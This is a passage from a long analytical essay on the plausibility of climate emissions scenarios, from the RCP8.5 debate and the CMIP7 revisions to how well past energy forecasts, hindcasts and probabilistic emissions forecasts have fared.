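Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues at the Woodwell Climate Research Center defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later in 2020. Warming depends mainly on the total CO2 people have emitted, so the three researchers compared totals instead of yearly figures. They found that total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020, including those from deforestation and other land use, were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that no other RCP was as close. They also expected RCP8.5 to remain the best match until 2050 under current and stated policies.

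Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the match with RCP8.5 depended on land-use emissions. Fossil emissions were lower than in RCP8.5, while estimated land-use emissions were higher, and the two differences cancelled out. The extra future emissions in RCP8.5 come from fossil fuels, and extra emissions from deforestation cannot keep growing enough to match a fivefold rise in coal use. Schwalm and colleagues stood by their result in a second reply.

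Cumulative emissions matter most for the climate, but they are slow to show that yearly emissions have departed from a scenario. RCP8.5 has fossil emissions of about 47 GtCO2 in 2026, and the actual figure is about 38, or 20% lower. If that gap opened steadily from zero in 2013, it adds up to only about 60 GtCO2, or 8% of all fossil emissions since 2005.

An error of 3 GtCO2 a year in the land-use figures would be enough to hide the gap, and an error of that size is possible because land-use emissions are much harder to estimate than fossil emissions. In 2021 the Global Carbon Project revised its recent land-use estimates downwards, which weakened the match that Schwalm and colleagues had found.

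### The decision of 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the high emissions of CMIP6 "have become implausible, based on trends in the costs of renewables", climate policy and recent emissions. Their wording implies that such emissions were once plausible. They cited the *Nature* comment and listed Ritchie and Dowlatabadi among the critics of the extreme scenarios.

The final emissions data came out on 1 September 2026. Hausfather ran the new and old scenarios through the same simple climate model:

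| Scenario | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (GtCO2) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| CMIP7 High | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| CMIP7 Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C |
| SSP1-1.9 | 110 | 1.5°C |

The highest scenario now has half the emissions of its predecessor. Until this year, the top of the range had hardly changed. Hausfather put warming in 2100 at 4.6°C for A1FI from the SRES set and 4.9°C for RCP8.5. RCP8.5 produces more warming than SSP5-8.5 despite lower CO2 emissions because it has more methane and nitrous oxide.

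The April design paper contained placeholder figures, and the final ones are lower. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compared CO2 from fossil fuels alone and found 4,349 GtCO2 for High in April but 3,438 in the final version. The designers had asked for emissions as high as plausible, and the modellers' total was about a fifth below the placeholder.

The new highest scenario, High, might even be too low. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) compares the SSPs with probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, a US research institute. The 95th percentile of those projections for 2100 is 53 GtCO2 below SSP5-8.5 and 9 below SSP3-7.0, or about 73 GtCO2 a year, compared with 55 in High. If the projections are right, the chance of exceeding High in 2100 is above 5%, which many planners would not call negligible. The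 projections are older than the CMIP7 scenarios, though, and do not reflect the latest trends.

### Progress or correction

*New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch agency where Van Vuuren works, gives the same reasons as the design paper for lowering the highest scenario. According to the report, new projections start lower because emissions have followed the medium scenarios. None of this shows whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible.

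Some researchers read the withdrawal as a success for climate policy. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, attributed it to climate action. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*, that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but that the world has since made it so. Global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the decade before the scenario appeared. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it was never a likely outcome, which is compatible with Smith's view because an unlikely future can still be plausible.

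Hausfather and colleagues tried to measure how much of the drop in projected warming came from progress and how much from correcting an unrealistic scenario. RCP8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the Medium scenario, which freezes current policies. They considered the average baseline in the IPCC's 2022 scenario database, which warms by about 3.5°C, a better guess than RCP8.5 at where the world was heading. The placeholder version of Medium warms by about 2.8°C, so progress accounts for 0.7°C of the difference. The other 1.0°C is the gap between RCP8.5 and the average baseline, and it counts as correction because that warming should not have been expected in the first place.

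This estimate is uncertain, as they acknowledged, because nobody can observe a world without the policies and cheaper technology. The final version of Medium reaches 2.9°C of warming, so the same subtraction now gives 0.6°C. Some baselines in the database were recent enough to include cheaper clean energy, so the estimate is too low.

A larger problem, with the opposite effect, is that income per person grew too fast in all the SSP baselines after 2005. The average baseline was therefore probably too warm regardless of climate policy, and some of the 0.7°C comes from correcting economic assumptions.

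Hausfather and colleagues also pointed to Climate Action Tracker, a group whose estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. This supports the claim of real progress but does not show how much came from policy and how much from technology. Hausfather and colleagues argued that the two cannot be separated cleanly. Solar panels became cheap partly because the US government funded early research, Germany and Japan subsidised installations, and China invested heavily in factories.

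Pielke argues that the old scenarios, including SSP3-7.0, were never plausible and that their withdrawal is a correction. The design paper names only SSP5-8.5, but it implies that SSP3-7.0 is also implausible, because a scenario "as high as plausible" now has a quarter less CO2 than SSP3-7.0. Pielke wants researchers to reconsider the tens of thousands of studies that used the old scenarios.

He proposes the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as the new reference. By his own figures, it runs from about 4.1 to 5.7 W/m², so most of it is above 4.5. He therefore goes too far in saying that it sits below RCP4.5, which researchers used to present as a policy success.

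The evidence best fits the intermediate position of Hausfather and colleagues. They conceded that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but thought a doubling was possible in 2011. The long record of steady coal use per person was already available in 2011, and it counted against RCP8.5 before solar power became cheap. A smaller increase in coal use would not have required such a departure from that record, but cheap solar power has made this increase less likely too.

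### The political claims

On 16 May 2026 US President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its own projections, RCP8.5, were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues replied in a Carbon Brief factcheck on 19 May that the IPCC did not develop RCP8.5, does not own it and had published nothing calling any scenario wrong. The IPCC said in a statement that it does not own the scenarios it assesses, though it did write the SRES set.

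A White House executive order of May 2025 was closer to the scientific literature. It called RCP8.5 a worst case and said that presenting it as likely was misleading. It also mentioned that the scenario assumes coal use beyond recoverable reserves, which is essentially Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's argument. The Associated Press's *Trump distorts recent revisions of scientific projections of global warming* (2026) reported that climate scientists responded to the new claims by explaining why they need unlikely scenarios and how clean energy had helped to flatten emissions.

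### The dispute over the new High scenario

Pielke also worries that researchers will misuse High as they misused RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High, which assumes a rollback of climate policy, is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

In September, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that the warming once described as the worst case "remains very much on the table". Their case depends partly on warming after 2100. The designers extended every scenario to 2500, and in Hausfather's model runs the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is about 25% in the Medium scenario and 60% in High.

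Pielke (2026) objected in *Fool Us Once* that the extensions are simple continuations that do not come from integrated assessment models, so nobody has judged them plausible. He found that CO2 emissions by 2150 under the High scenario are about the same as those by 2100 under RCP8.5.

His fossil fuel totals up to 2100 are 7,380 GtCO2 for SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, and 3,438 for High. To reach the SSP5-8.5 total by 2150, High would have to average almost 80 GtCO2 a year after 2100, compared with about 53 in 2100. Emissions in the extension rise well above the highest level the modellers reached before 2100. The extension is a fair way to explore what happens if emissions stay high, and PBL makes the same comparison with 2150. But the 60% chance of exceeding 4°C applies only if emissions follow that path, and readers could easily mistake it for a forecast.

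Warming of more than 4°C is also possible by 2100. Hausfather's 5–95% range for High in that year is 2.6°C to 4.4°C, because researchers do not know exactly how sensitive the climate is or how much CO2 the land and oceans will keep absorbing. The upper end is close to the central estimate for SSP5-8.5, so studies of a world 4°C warmer remain useful even though the scenarios no longer include emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5.

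### The low end

SSP1-1.9 was the lowest of the main CMIP6 scenarios and the one that kept warming closest to 1.5°C. Yearly CO2 emissions are now further from SSP1-1.9 than from SSP5-8.5, at about 13 GtCO2 above the first and 8 GtCO2 below the second in 2026.

Emissions have exceeded SSP1-1.9 because governments did not make the rapid cuts it required from 2020. Emissions that low are also unlikely in the probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, whose 5th percentile stays above SSP1-1.9 until 2100.

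The new Very Low scenario emits about 200 GtCO2 more than SSP1-1.9 between 2024 and 2100, which is less than five years of emissions at the current rate. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 GtCO2 adds about 0.45°C, so 200 GtCO2 adds about 0.1°C, the difference in the table. The two scenarios differ more in the decades before 2100. Warming in Very Low peaks at around 1.8°C in the middle of the century and then declines. The peak has about a 90% chance of exceeding 1.5°C and about a 30% chance of exceeding 2°C.

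To cool the planet again, people have to remove CO2 from the air. In the Very Low scenario, they remove 655 GtCO2 by 2150. In Low-to-Negative, which overshoots further, they remove 2,360 GtCO2, and by 2100 machines that filter CO2 directly from the air remove about 16 GtCO2 a year. About 1,750 of the 2,360 GtCO2 is stored underground, more than the 1,460 GtCO2 that Gidden and colleagues (2025) considered a prudent limit.

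These machines barely exist today, just as companies make hardly any vehicle fuel from coal. The designers say they accounted for limits on the growth of such technologies. But a scenario that depends on a new industry growing enormously deserves the same scrutiny at either end of the range.

The Very Low scenario also needs emissions to start falling quickly. It reaches net zero CO2 around the middle of the century, which requires emissions to fall by an average of about 1.7 GtCO2 a year from now on. Fossil emissions are on course to fall by about 0.15 GtCO2 in 2026, while total CO2 emissions are on course for a record high.

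## Longer records: old energy forecasts and models rerun over the past

The oldest IPCC scenarios have run for only about a third of the time they cover, and the SSPs for much less. For a longer record, researchers can check old forecasts whose target year has passed, or start one of today's models in a past year and compare its results with what followed, a test called a hindcast. Few have done either. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003) criticised forecasters because they "rarely do retrospectives".

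### Forecasts of US energy use in 2000

In the 1960s and 1970s many forecasters estimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared some of these forecasts with the 103 EJ of primary energy the country used that year. The last column of the table gives each forecast's average error per year up to 2000.

| Forecast | Published | Projected for 2000 (EJ) | Too high by | Growth error (points a year) |
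|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | 37% | 0.8 |
| Dupree and West, for the US government | 1972 | 201 | 95% | 2.4 |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% | 2.3 |

The 1972 forecast was for energy use to grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for several decades, and forecasters assumed this would continue. Then the 1973 oil embargo raised prices, Americans started to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy.

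Knowing future prices would not have made these forecasts accurate. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the real ones in 2000, but still overestimated energy use that year by 63%. Alan Sanstad and colleagues later found that forecasts of this type get energy use in 2000 right only if the modeller enters prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed this to the models' inability to represent technical change.

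The oldest forecast in the table was the most accurate, so a longer horizon does not always mean a larger error. The error depends more on whether the forecast was made just before a break in the trend. The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because it underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled. By 2000 it was 37% too high. Its lead author, Hans Landsberg, concluded that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

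The US Department of Energy collected dozens of forecasts made in the 1970s, and actual US energy use in 2000 was at the bottom of their range. The physicist Amory Lovins, who wanted to show that the country could manage with much less energy, made a forecast that was not in that collection and was almost exactly right about the 2000 total. But energy use in his scenario was falling by 2000, while actual use rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. His scenario also had renewables at 26% of supply, when the actual share was 7%.

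Some of the forecasts that proved too high may have helped to prevent the energy use they predicted. Craig and colleagues cited interviews suggesting that several of the 1970s forecasts influenced energy policy. These forecasts are hard to check for the same reason as no-policy baselines, since nobody can say how much energy Americans would have used without the warnings.

Even the highest IPCC scenarios have so far been more accurate than the mainstream forecasts of the 1970s. In RCP8.5, fossil emissions grow about one percentage point a year faster between 2005 and 2026 than they actually did, which is less than half the error of those forecasts.

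### Official US outlooks since 1982

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published a long-range outlook almost every year since 1982. Its main projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws don't change, which makes it a national counterpart to CMIP7's Medium scenario.

*The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compared the outlooks with later data. Projections of energy use were off by about 2% on average up to nine years ahead and by about 4% at 10 to 13 years, and were usually too low.

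These small errors were the result of much larger ones that mostly cancelled out. In projections of ten years or more, GDP was over 15% too high and energy intensity over 15% too low. If both errors were exactly 15%, projected energy use would be 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 of the true figure, or about 2% too low.

O'Neill and Desai argued that the GDP error alone did not account for both errors, because the EIA's model calculates energy demand largely from GDP. With the correct GDP, the model would have projected much too little energy use. They suggested that the model might respond too weakly to rising incomes, or assume energy prices that were too high or too much progress in efficiency, but they did not test these explanations. They warned that correcting only one of the two errors would make the energy projections worse.

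They also separated errors in the long-run trend from yearly variation, which is caused by things like the weather and which the model does not try to predict. Yearly variation accounted for about one percentage point of the error. In forecasts more than about seven years ahead, trend errors were two to three times as large. Accuracy did not improve between 1982 and the early 2000s, even though the EIA replaced its model in the middle of that period.

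Later outlooks missed in the opposite direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers the reference cases published since 1994:

| Quantity | Average error, ignoring direction | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
| CO2 emissions from energy | 15% | 80% |
| Coal use | 36% | 80% |
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |

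US energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the overestimates to new efficiency rules, weak growth after the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards activities that need less energy. Cheap shale gas also displaced coal in power stations. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power, but the reference case had to assume that they would expire. Part of the error therefore comes from assuming that laws won't change, which Medium also does.

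The EIA's GDP projections show how strongly forecasters rely on the recent past. The 1996 outlook, published after a few years of weak growth, projected 2.0% a year up to 2015, but the economy grew by 2.5%. The 2001 outlook, published at the end of a boom, projected 3.0% a year up to 2019, but the economy grew by 2.1%. This fits the explanation that the SRES and SSP teams also extended recent trends.

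The EIA also publishes alternative cases with higher or lower economic growth, oil prices and fuel supplies, but actual outcomes sometimes fell outside their range. In some years the United States produced more natural gas than the EIA projected even in its case with abundant oil and gas, because shale gas drilling improved so quickly.

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested the outlooks of 2003 to 2014 against data up to 2015. For 10 of the 18 quantities, the reference case did worse than assuming that the latest observed value would never change. The decade was flat, which favoured the no-change rule, so this result doesn't show that forecasting models are useless. But a model should be compared with a simple rule before anyone calls it accurate.

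### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has one of the longest records of any global scenario set. The team's model, World3, treats population, industrial capital, resources and pollution as stocks that rise and fall and affect one another. For example, as factories use up resources, industry has to spend more to extract what remains and has less left for new factories.

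For the "standard run", the team fitted the model to data from 1900 to 1970 and then ran it forward assuming no change in behaviour. Industry and population grow until resources become scarce, and then both decline steeply in the 21st century. The book did not predict a collapse before 2000, though people often believe it did.

Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, compared the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted well, and better than the scenarios in which technology or changed behaviour prevents a collapse. Turner (2014) updated the comparison with newer data.

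In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with still newer data. The standard run was no longer among the two best matches. Those were a scenario with twice as many resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with very fast technical progress, which has a decline but no collapse. The scenario with the smallest decline fitted worst. The differences were often still small, though, and Herrington noted that the four paths diverge much more after 2020.

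So almost 50 years of data were not enough to show whether the model's world collapses. Growth looks similar in all the scenarios until something stops it, and the amount of resources and the pace of technical progress determine when that happens. Craig and colleagues described how critics in the 1970s added innovation and substitution between resources to the model, after which it no longer tended to collapse. A good match during the growth years is therefore weak evidence about the assumptions that cause the decline. Similarly, a good match with CMIP7's High or High-to-Low scenario before mid-century would be weak evidence about that scenario's assumptions for later decades.

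In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data better. The model still produced overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. The close fit to past data doesn't count as a successful test, because they chose the parameters to produce it. The model now projects that industrial output will start to fall within about a decade, a prediction that can be tested.

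### Restarting the models in the past

To run a hindcast, modellers first adjust the model until it reproduces the data for a chosen past year. They then enter the population, income and other figures that the model does not calculate itself, and run it forward to a year with known results.

GCAM's developers have run several hindcasts of the model, which is behind CMIP7's High scenario. In *Hindcasting and IAMs* (2012), Chaturvedi, Smith and colleagues described a version with separate energy systems for the 50 US states. They started it from 1990 data, entered the real population and GDP, used rules of thumb for many other inputs, and compared the results with a version that started from 2005.

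Chaturvedi, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Model Evaluation and Hindcasting*, modelled energy use in US buildings, again starting in 1990, and compared the results with data up to 2010. The model partly missed short-term changes, but they concluded that the long-term insights from such models are "fairly robust". A 20-year test of one sector in one country cannot support such a broad conclusion, though they described their work as a first step.

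Calvin, Wise and colleagues (2017), in *A Hindcast Experiment Using the GCAM 3.0 Agriculture and Land-Use Module*, ran the farming part of GCAM from 1990 to 2010 for nine crops in 14 regions. The results matched the historical record well in some areas and poorly in others. When the model used actual crop yields, its simulated farmers in effect knew the size of each harvest before planting and changed their crop areas too much from year to year. The results improved when they planted according to expected yields instead. The model also could not predict the large effects of farm policy changes during the period.

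Snyder, Link and Calvin (2017), in *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments*, examined the same module and objected that researchers often judge hindcasts by global totals, which can hide poor results in individual regions. Global totals also hid regional errors in the IPCC scenarios, where errors for the OECD and the rest of the world offset each other.

*Global energy model hindcasting* (Fujimori, Dai and colleagues, 2016) tested an integrated assessment model over a longer period, 1981 to 2010, by entering social and economic data and letting the model calculate energy use. The model reproduced the world total well, but that total is easy to estimate without a model. World GDP grew by 2.8% a year at market exchange rates between 1990 and 2018, and world energy intensity fell by about 1.1% a year in the decades before 2008. The difference gives energy growth of 1.7%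 a year, almost exactly what happened. This estimate benefits from hindsight because the intensity figure comes partly from the same years, but the parameters of most models also come partly from the years being tested.

Fujimori and colleagues also chose the period partly because it suited the model's structure. Their run starts after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which made the forecasts for 2000 badly wrong.

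### Britain's power stations

Many energy models calculate the cheapest way to meet demand. Trutnevyte (2016) found in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* that half of the 30 integrated assessment models used for the IPCC's 2014 report work this way. Four fifths of those models also assume perfect foresight, meaning that planners in the model know all future costs and demand.

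Trutnevyte built a model of this kind for British electricity and ran it from 1990 to 2014 in five-year steps. The inputs included actual electricity demand, the dates when old plants closed, and historical costs where records existed. From these, the model calculated which power stations to build. Trutnevyte then used the same prices to calculate the cost of what Britain built.

The real path cost 16% more than the cheapest one when future costs were discounted at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. Because some cost data were uncertain, Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate with different assumptions, and the gap was always between 9% and 23%. For the period up to 2004, it was about 5% in most runs, so it widened over time.

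The model also built fewer gas plants than British companies did in their rush to gas in the 1990s, and more coal and nuclear plants. Its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000, but not the government's wish to bring new companies into a market dominated by coal. Later it built almost no wind or solar power, because it contained no climate policy.

Nobody in 1992 knew the gas price of 2005, so part of the extra 9–23% in cost comes from investors not knowing the future. The results therefore do not show that investors behaved irrationally. Trutnevyte suggested running the model without perfect foresight to measure the effect of this uncertainty.

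Trutnevyte also generated 500 alternatives that cost up to 23% more than the cheapest path. The capacity of individual technologies such as coal, gas and nuclear varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts across them. Some were dominated by coal and others included offshore wind. The real emissions fell within their range. The real costs did too, but this was inevitable because Trutnevyte had set the 23% limit to match the largest gap found in the earlier runs.

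An IPCC marker scenario from a cost-minimising model is a single cheapest path, but many other paths cost nearly as much and emit very different amounts of CO2. Britain was liberalising its electricity market at the time, so the size of the gap may not apply to other countries.

### What a hindcast can test

Modellers running a hindcast already know what happened. Even if they try to be fair, they are unlikely to leave out a technology that they know became important. They have often fitted the model's parameters to data from the same decades. Many hindcasts also use actual population, income and prices, which nobody knows when making a projection.

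An invented example shows what this leaves out. A scenario has income per person growing 2.5% a year, and the model assumes that energy use per person grows 0.6% for every 1% of income growth, so it projects that energy use per person will grow 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5% a year. Income per person actually grows 1.7% a year, and energy use per person grows 1.0%.

In a hindcast, the modeller enters actual income growth and gets 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02%, almost exactly the observed rate, even though the original projection was half a percentage point a year too high. The hindcast tests how the model responds to income, so it cannot reveal an error in the income projection, which was the main error in the SSP baselines after 2005.

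A model's inputs can matter more than the model. Craig and colleagues described a costly, multi-year energy study at IIASA. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of the study's main assumptions.

A bad hindcast is more informative than a good one. If a model fails even when it has the correct inputs and its builders know the outcome, something is wrong with how it responds to those inputs. Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is a similar case, because it was far too high even though the energy prices they assumed were close to the real ones.

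### How errors grow with time

The EIA's 2022 review gives the best figures on how errors grow. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average error.

| Quantity | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 2% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
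| CO2 emissions from energy | 3% | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Coal use | 5% | 21% | 41% | 62% |

Errors are much larger for coal than for total energy, because a power company that burns less coal usually burns more of another fuel. Errors for CO2 are in between, since switching fuels changes emissions even when energy use stays the same.

If the errors came from independent yearly shocks, their spread would grow with the square root of time and be 1.7 times as large after 15 years as after 5. If each projection had the wrong constant growth rate, the spread would be 3 times as large. For CO2 it was 2.2 times as large, so the real errors were a mixture of the two.

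Past forecast errors are a useful guide to the uncertainty in a new forecast's first decade. Kaack and colleagues used the errors in earlier EIA outlooks to build ranges around the agency's reference case. At two to nine years ahead, these ranges predicted the outcomes better than the EIA's own alternative cases for all 18 quantities.

Extending the record to 2100 is much more speculative. The two rules would turn the 16% spread after 15 years into about 36% or 80% after 75 years. The Medium scenario has emissions of 34 GtCO2 in 2100, so the spread would be 12 to 27 GtCO2. The gap between Medium and High is 21 GtCO2, so a miss as large as that gap would not be extraordinary.

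This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty for the world, because errors in different countries partly cancel, as they do in population projections. But the EIA's record since 1994 contains no break as large as the one in the 1970s, when forecasts missed by 60% or more within 30 years.

About 80% of the EIA's emissions projections were too high, but that is a weak reason to lower Medium. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting for past bias made the EIA's projections worse for most quantities. The errors had changed direction before, with projections of energy use mostly too low in the early outlooks and mostly too high in the later ones. A better reason to expect Medium to be too high is that governments may add new climate policies, though it could be too low if they abandon existing ones.

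Craig and colleagues thought that people could never trust long-range energy models the way they trust calculations of satellite orbits. Such trust requires relationships that stay the same over time and do not depend on conditions outside the model. Physical laws meet these requirements, but the earlier link between energy use and GDP no longer held after 1973.

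## Probability forecasts and expert judgement as a yardstick

Every EIA outlook has a reference case, so Kaack and colleagues could test the outlooks against a no-change rule, and they found that the EIA often did worse. An IPCC scenario set has no best guess and no probabilities, so nobody can score it or check whether it beats a simple rule such as extending the trend.

In an invented example, three forecasters each give a range for emissions in 2036 and a 90% chance that it will contain the outcome. Because the ranges come with a probability, statisticians can score each one by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

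| Forecast for 2036 (GtCO2) | Score if emissions are 38 | Score if emissions are 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: 36–42 | 6 | 66 |
| Expert B: 30–50 | 20 | 20 |
| Extending the trend: 34–46 | 12 | 12 |

Expert A's forecast is better than the trend in the first case and far worse in the second. Expert B's range contains both outcomes but is so wide that it does worse than the trend each time. Resources for the Future noted that scenarios without relative likelihoods are also of limited use in judging the chances of meeting the Paris Agreement's goals.

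Several groups have published probability forecasts since the 2001 dispute. Some extend past trends statistically, and others rely on expert judgement or on models of how societies respond to climate change.

### Simulating the Kaya factors

Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, based their forecast on data for 1960 to 2010. They combined energy intensity and carbon intensity into one factor, CO2 per dollar of GDP, so each country's emissions are population × income per person × CO2 per dollar. They used the UN's probability projections for population.

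For income, they treated the United States as the frontier. Its income grows at an average rate plus a random shock each year. Every other country follows a rule about its gap to the US, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two incomes:

gap this year = φ × gap last year + random shock

If φ is 0.98, a country with a quarter of US income grows about 2.8% faster than the US in the first year. If φ is 1, it grows at the same rate as the US. The OECD team's catch-up rule for the SSPs is similar, but Raftery and colleagues estimated each country's φ from its own history. The median estimate was 1 for 110 of the 152 countries, and those 110 have 39% of the world's population. Raftery and colleagues therefore projected slower growth in developing countries than the SSPs did.

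CO2 per dollar has peaked in most countries and then declined. Raftery and colleagues fitted a steady decline with random shocks to the years after each country's peak. Their forecast optimistically assumes that CO2 per dollar also falls from 2010 onwards in the thirteen countries where it had not peaked by 2003.

They then simulated the future many times. Each run draws growth rates and shocks that fit the historical data, multiplies the three factors for every country up to 2100 and adds up the emissions. The stated range covers the middle 90% of the runs, and a relationship from the IPCC's 2014 report converts total emissions into warming.

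World income per person grows by about 1.8% a year in this forecast and CO2 per dollar falls by about 1.9%, so emissions per person change little. Median emissions are between RCP4.5 and RCP6.0. Median warming in 2100 is 3.2°C, with a 90% range of 2.0–4.9°C. Income accounts for 50% of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100, CO2 per dollar for 48% and population for only 2%.

Raftery and colleagues also tested the method on past emissions by refitting the model with data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000 and forecasting emissions to 2010 each time. World emissions were inside the 90% range in all three tests. The largest error was for the fast growth after 2000, which was well above the median forecast. This is a better check than most scenario sets have had, but the tests are not independent because all three include the decade from 2000 to 2010. The longest test covers 30 years, a third of the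 90 years covered by the forecast.

Liu and Raftery (2021), in *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%*, added data for 2011 to 2015, when emissions grew more slowly. The new data lowered the median forecast for emissions in 2100 from 42 to 34 GtCO2. Median warming fell to 2.8°C (90% range 2.1–3.9°C), partly because they had also improved the temperature model. In a separate test of that model, observed temperatures for 2006 to 2015 were well inside the range it forecast from earlier data.

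The new median is very close to CMIP7's Medium scenario, which has 34 GtCO2 in 2100 and 2.9°C of warming, although the forecast extends past trends and the scenario assumes the policies of 2025 stay in place. But the median dropped by a fifth after five years of new data, so it could easily move again.

Liu and Raftery also gave each country a probability of meeting its Paris pledge. They gave the United States a 2% chance of cutting emissions to 26% below the 2005 level by 2025. US emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level in 2024, and the country missed the target. This result favours the forecast, though a much less confident forecast of a miss would also have been right.

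### Welch's test of the SSPs

Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, used a simpler method and reached a much harsher conclusion, that all five SSPs are implausible. Welch, a finance economist at UCLA, used world totals instead of country data, taken from the EIA and starting in 1981. In the model, income per person, CO2 per dollar and CO2 per person each follow a random walk, in which the logarithm changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock.

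Welch built three scenarios without new climate policy from the 1st percentile, the middle and the 99th percentile of the factors. Their cumulative emissions to 2100 are about 2,900, 4,200 and 6,300 GtCO2. Welch matched these to forcing levels of roughly 4.5, 6.5 and 7.0 W/m² and suggested that climate modellers focus on the range from RCP4.5 to RCP7.0.

This range is more convincing than the verdict on the five SSPs, which depends on three questionable steps.

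The first is a mix-up of units. Welch's medium case has 10.3 billion people and an income per person of $74,800, which makes a GDP of $770 trillion, but the same table gives $543 trillion. Welch apparently converted GDP into the older dollars that the SSPs use but did not convert income per person, which would be about $53,000 in those dollars.

Second, the ranges are too narrow. Welch calculated the spread from future shocks alone, as if the long-run average growth rate were known exactly. The yearly shocks to income growth have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so an average estimated from 40 years of data has a standard error of about 0.27 points. Over 79 years, that error adds more uncertainty than the shocks do.

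The table shows the effect of correcting these two steps. Each percentage is the chance that world income per person in 2100 will be lower than in the scenario.

| Scenario | Income in 2100 | Welch | In the same dollars | Also with uncertain average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | $81,000 | 70% | 99.8% | 95% |
| SSP2 | $59,000 | 6% | 77% | 67% |
| SSP3 | $21,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.02% |
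| SSP4 | $38,000 | 0.0006% | 1.6% | 11% |
| SSP5 | $140,000 | 99.998% | Almost 100% | 99.99% |

SSP2 and SSP4 now look ordinary. SSP3 and SSP5 still look extreme, although Christensen and colleagues projected that growth outside the range between them was fairly likely. A random walk fitted to 40 fairly stable years of global data greatly underestimates the chance of a long change in the growth rate.

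The third questionable step is that Welch rejected SSP1 and SSP2, largely on the grounds that their CO2 per dollar falls implausibly fast. But the versions compared were SSP1-2.6 and SSP2-4.5, which are mitigation scenarios, so a forecast without new policy cannot show that they are implausible.

The result for emissions per person does not depend on dollars. SSP5-8.5 reaches 17 tonnes of CO2 per person in 2100, compared with about 5 tonnes now, and is above the 99% range of 3.9–10.4 tonnes in Welch's forecast. This agrees with other evidence against the highest scenario. SSP3's 6.8 tonnes is close to the middle of the forecast.

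### Asking experts

Statistical models cannot account for things that have not happened yet, such as a sudden switch to cheap solar power. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined statistics with expert judgement. It used probability projections of population, a statistical model of income growth adjusted with a survey of economists, and a second survey in which ten experts gave ranges for future emissions, taking into account how they expected climate policy to develop.

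Experts in surveys like this can be overconfident. To test for this, Rennert and colleagues first asked each expert 11 questions about their own field. The researchers could look up the answers, but the experts did not know them and gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about one correct answer in ten should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

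Each expert got one score for accuracy, meaning how well their ranges matched the true answers, and another for how narrow the ranges were. An expert's weight in the final forecast depended on the product of the two scores. The accuracy scores varied far more between experts, so they had the most effect on the weights.

Half of the ten emissions experts passed the usual statistical threshold for accuracy, compared with a quarter of the 530 experts in 49 earlier panels. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges was also the least accurate and got almost no weight. Weighting all ten experts equally instead made the combined ranges roughly 30% wider.

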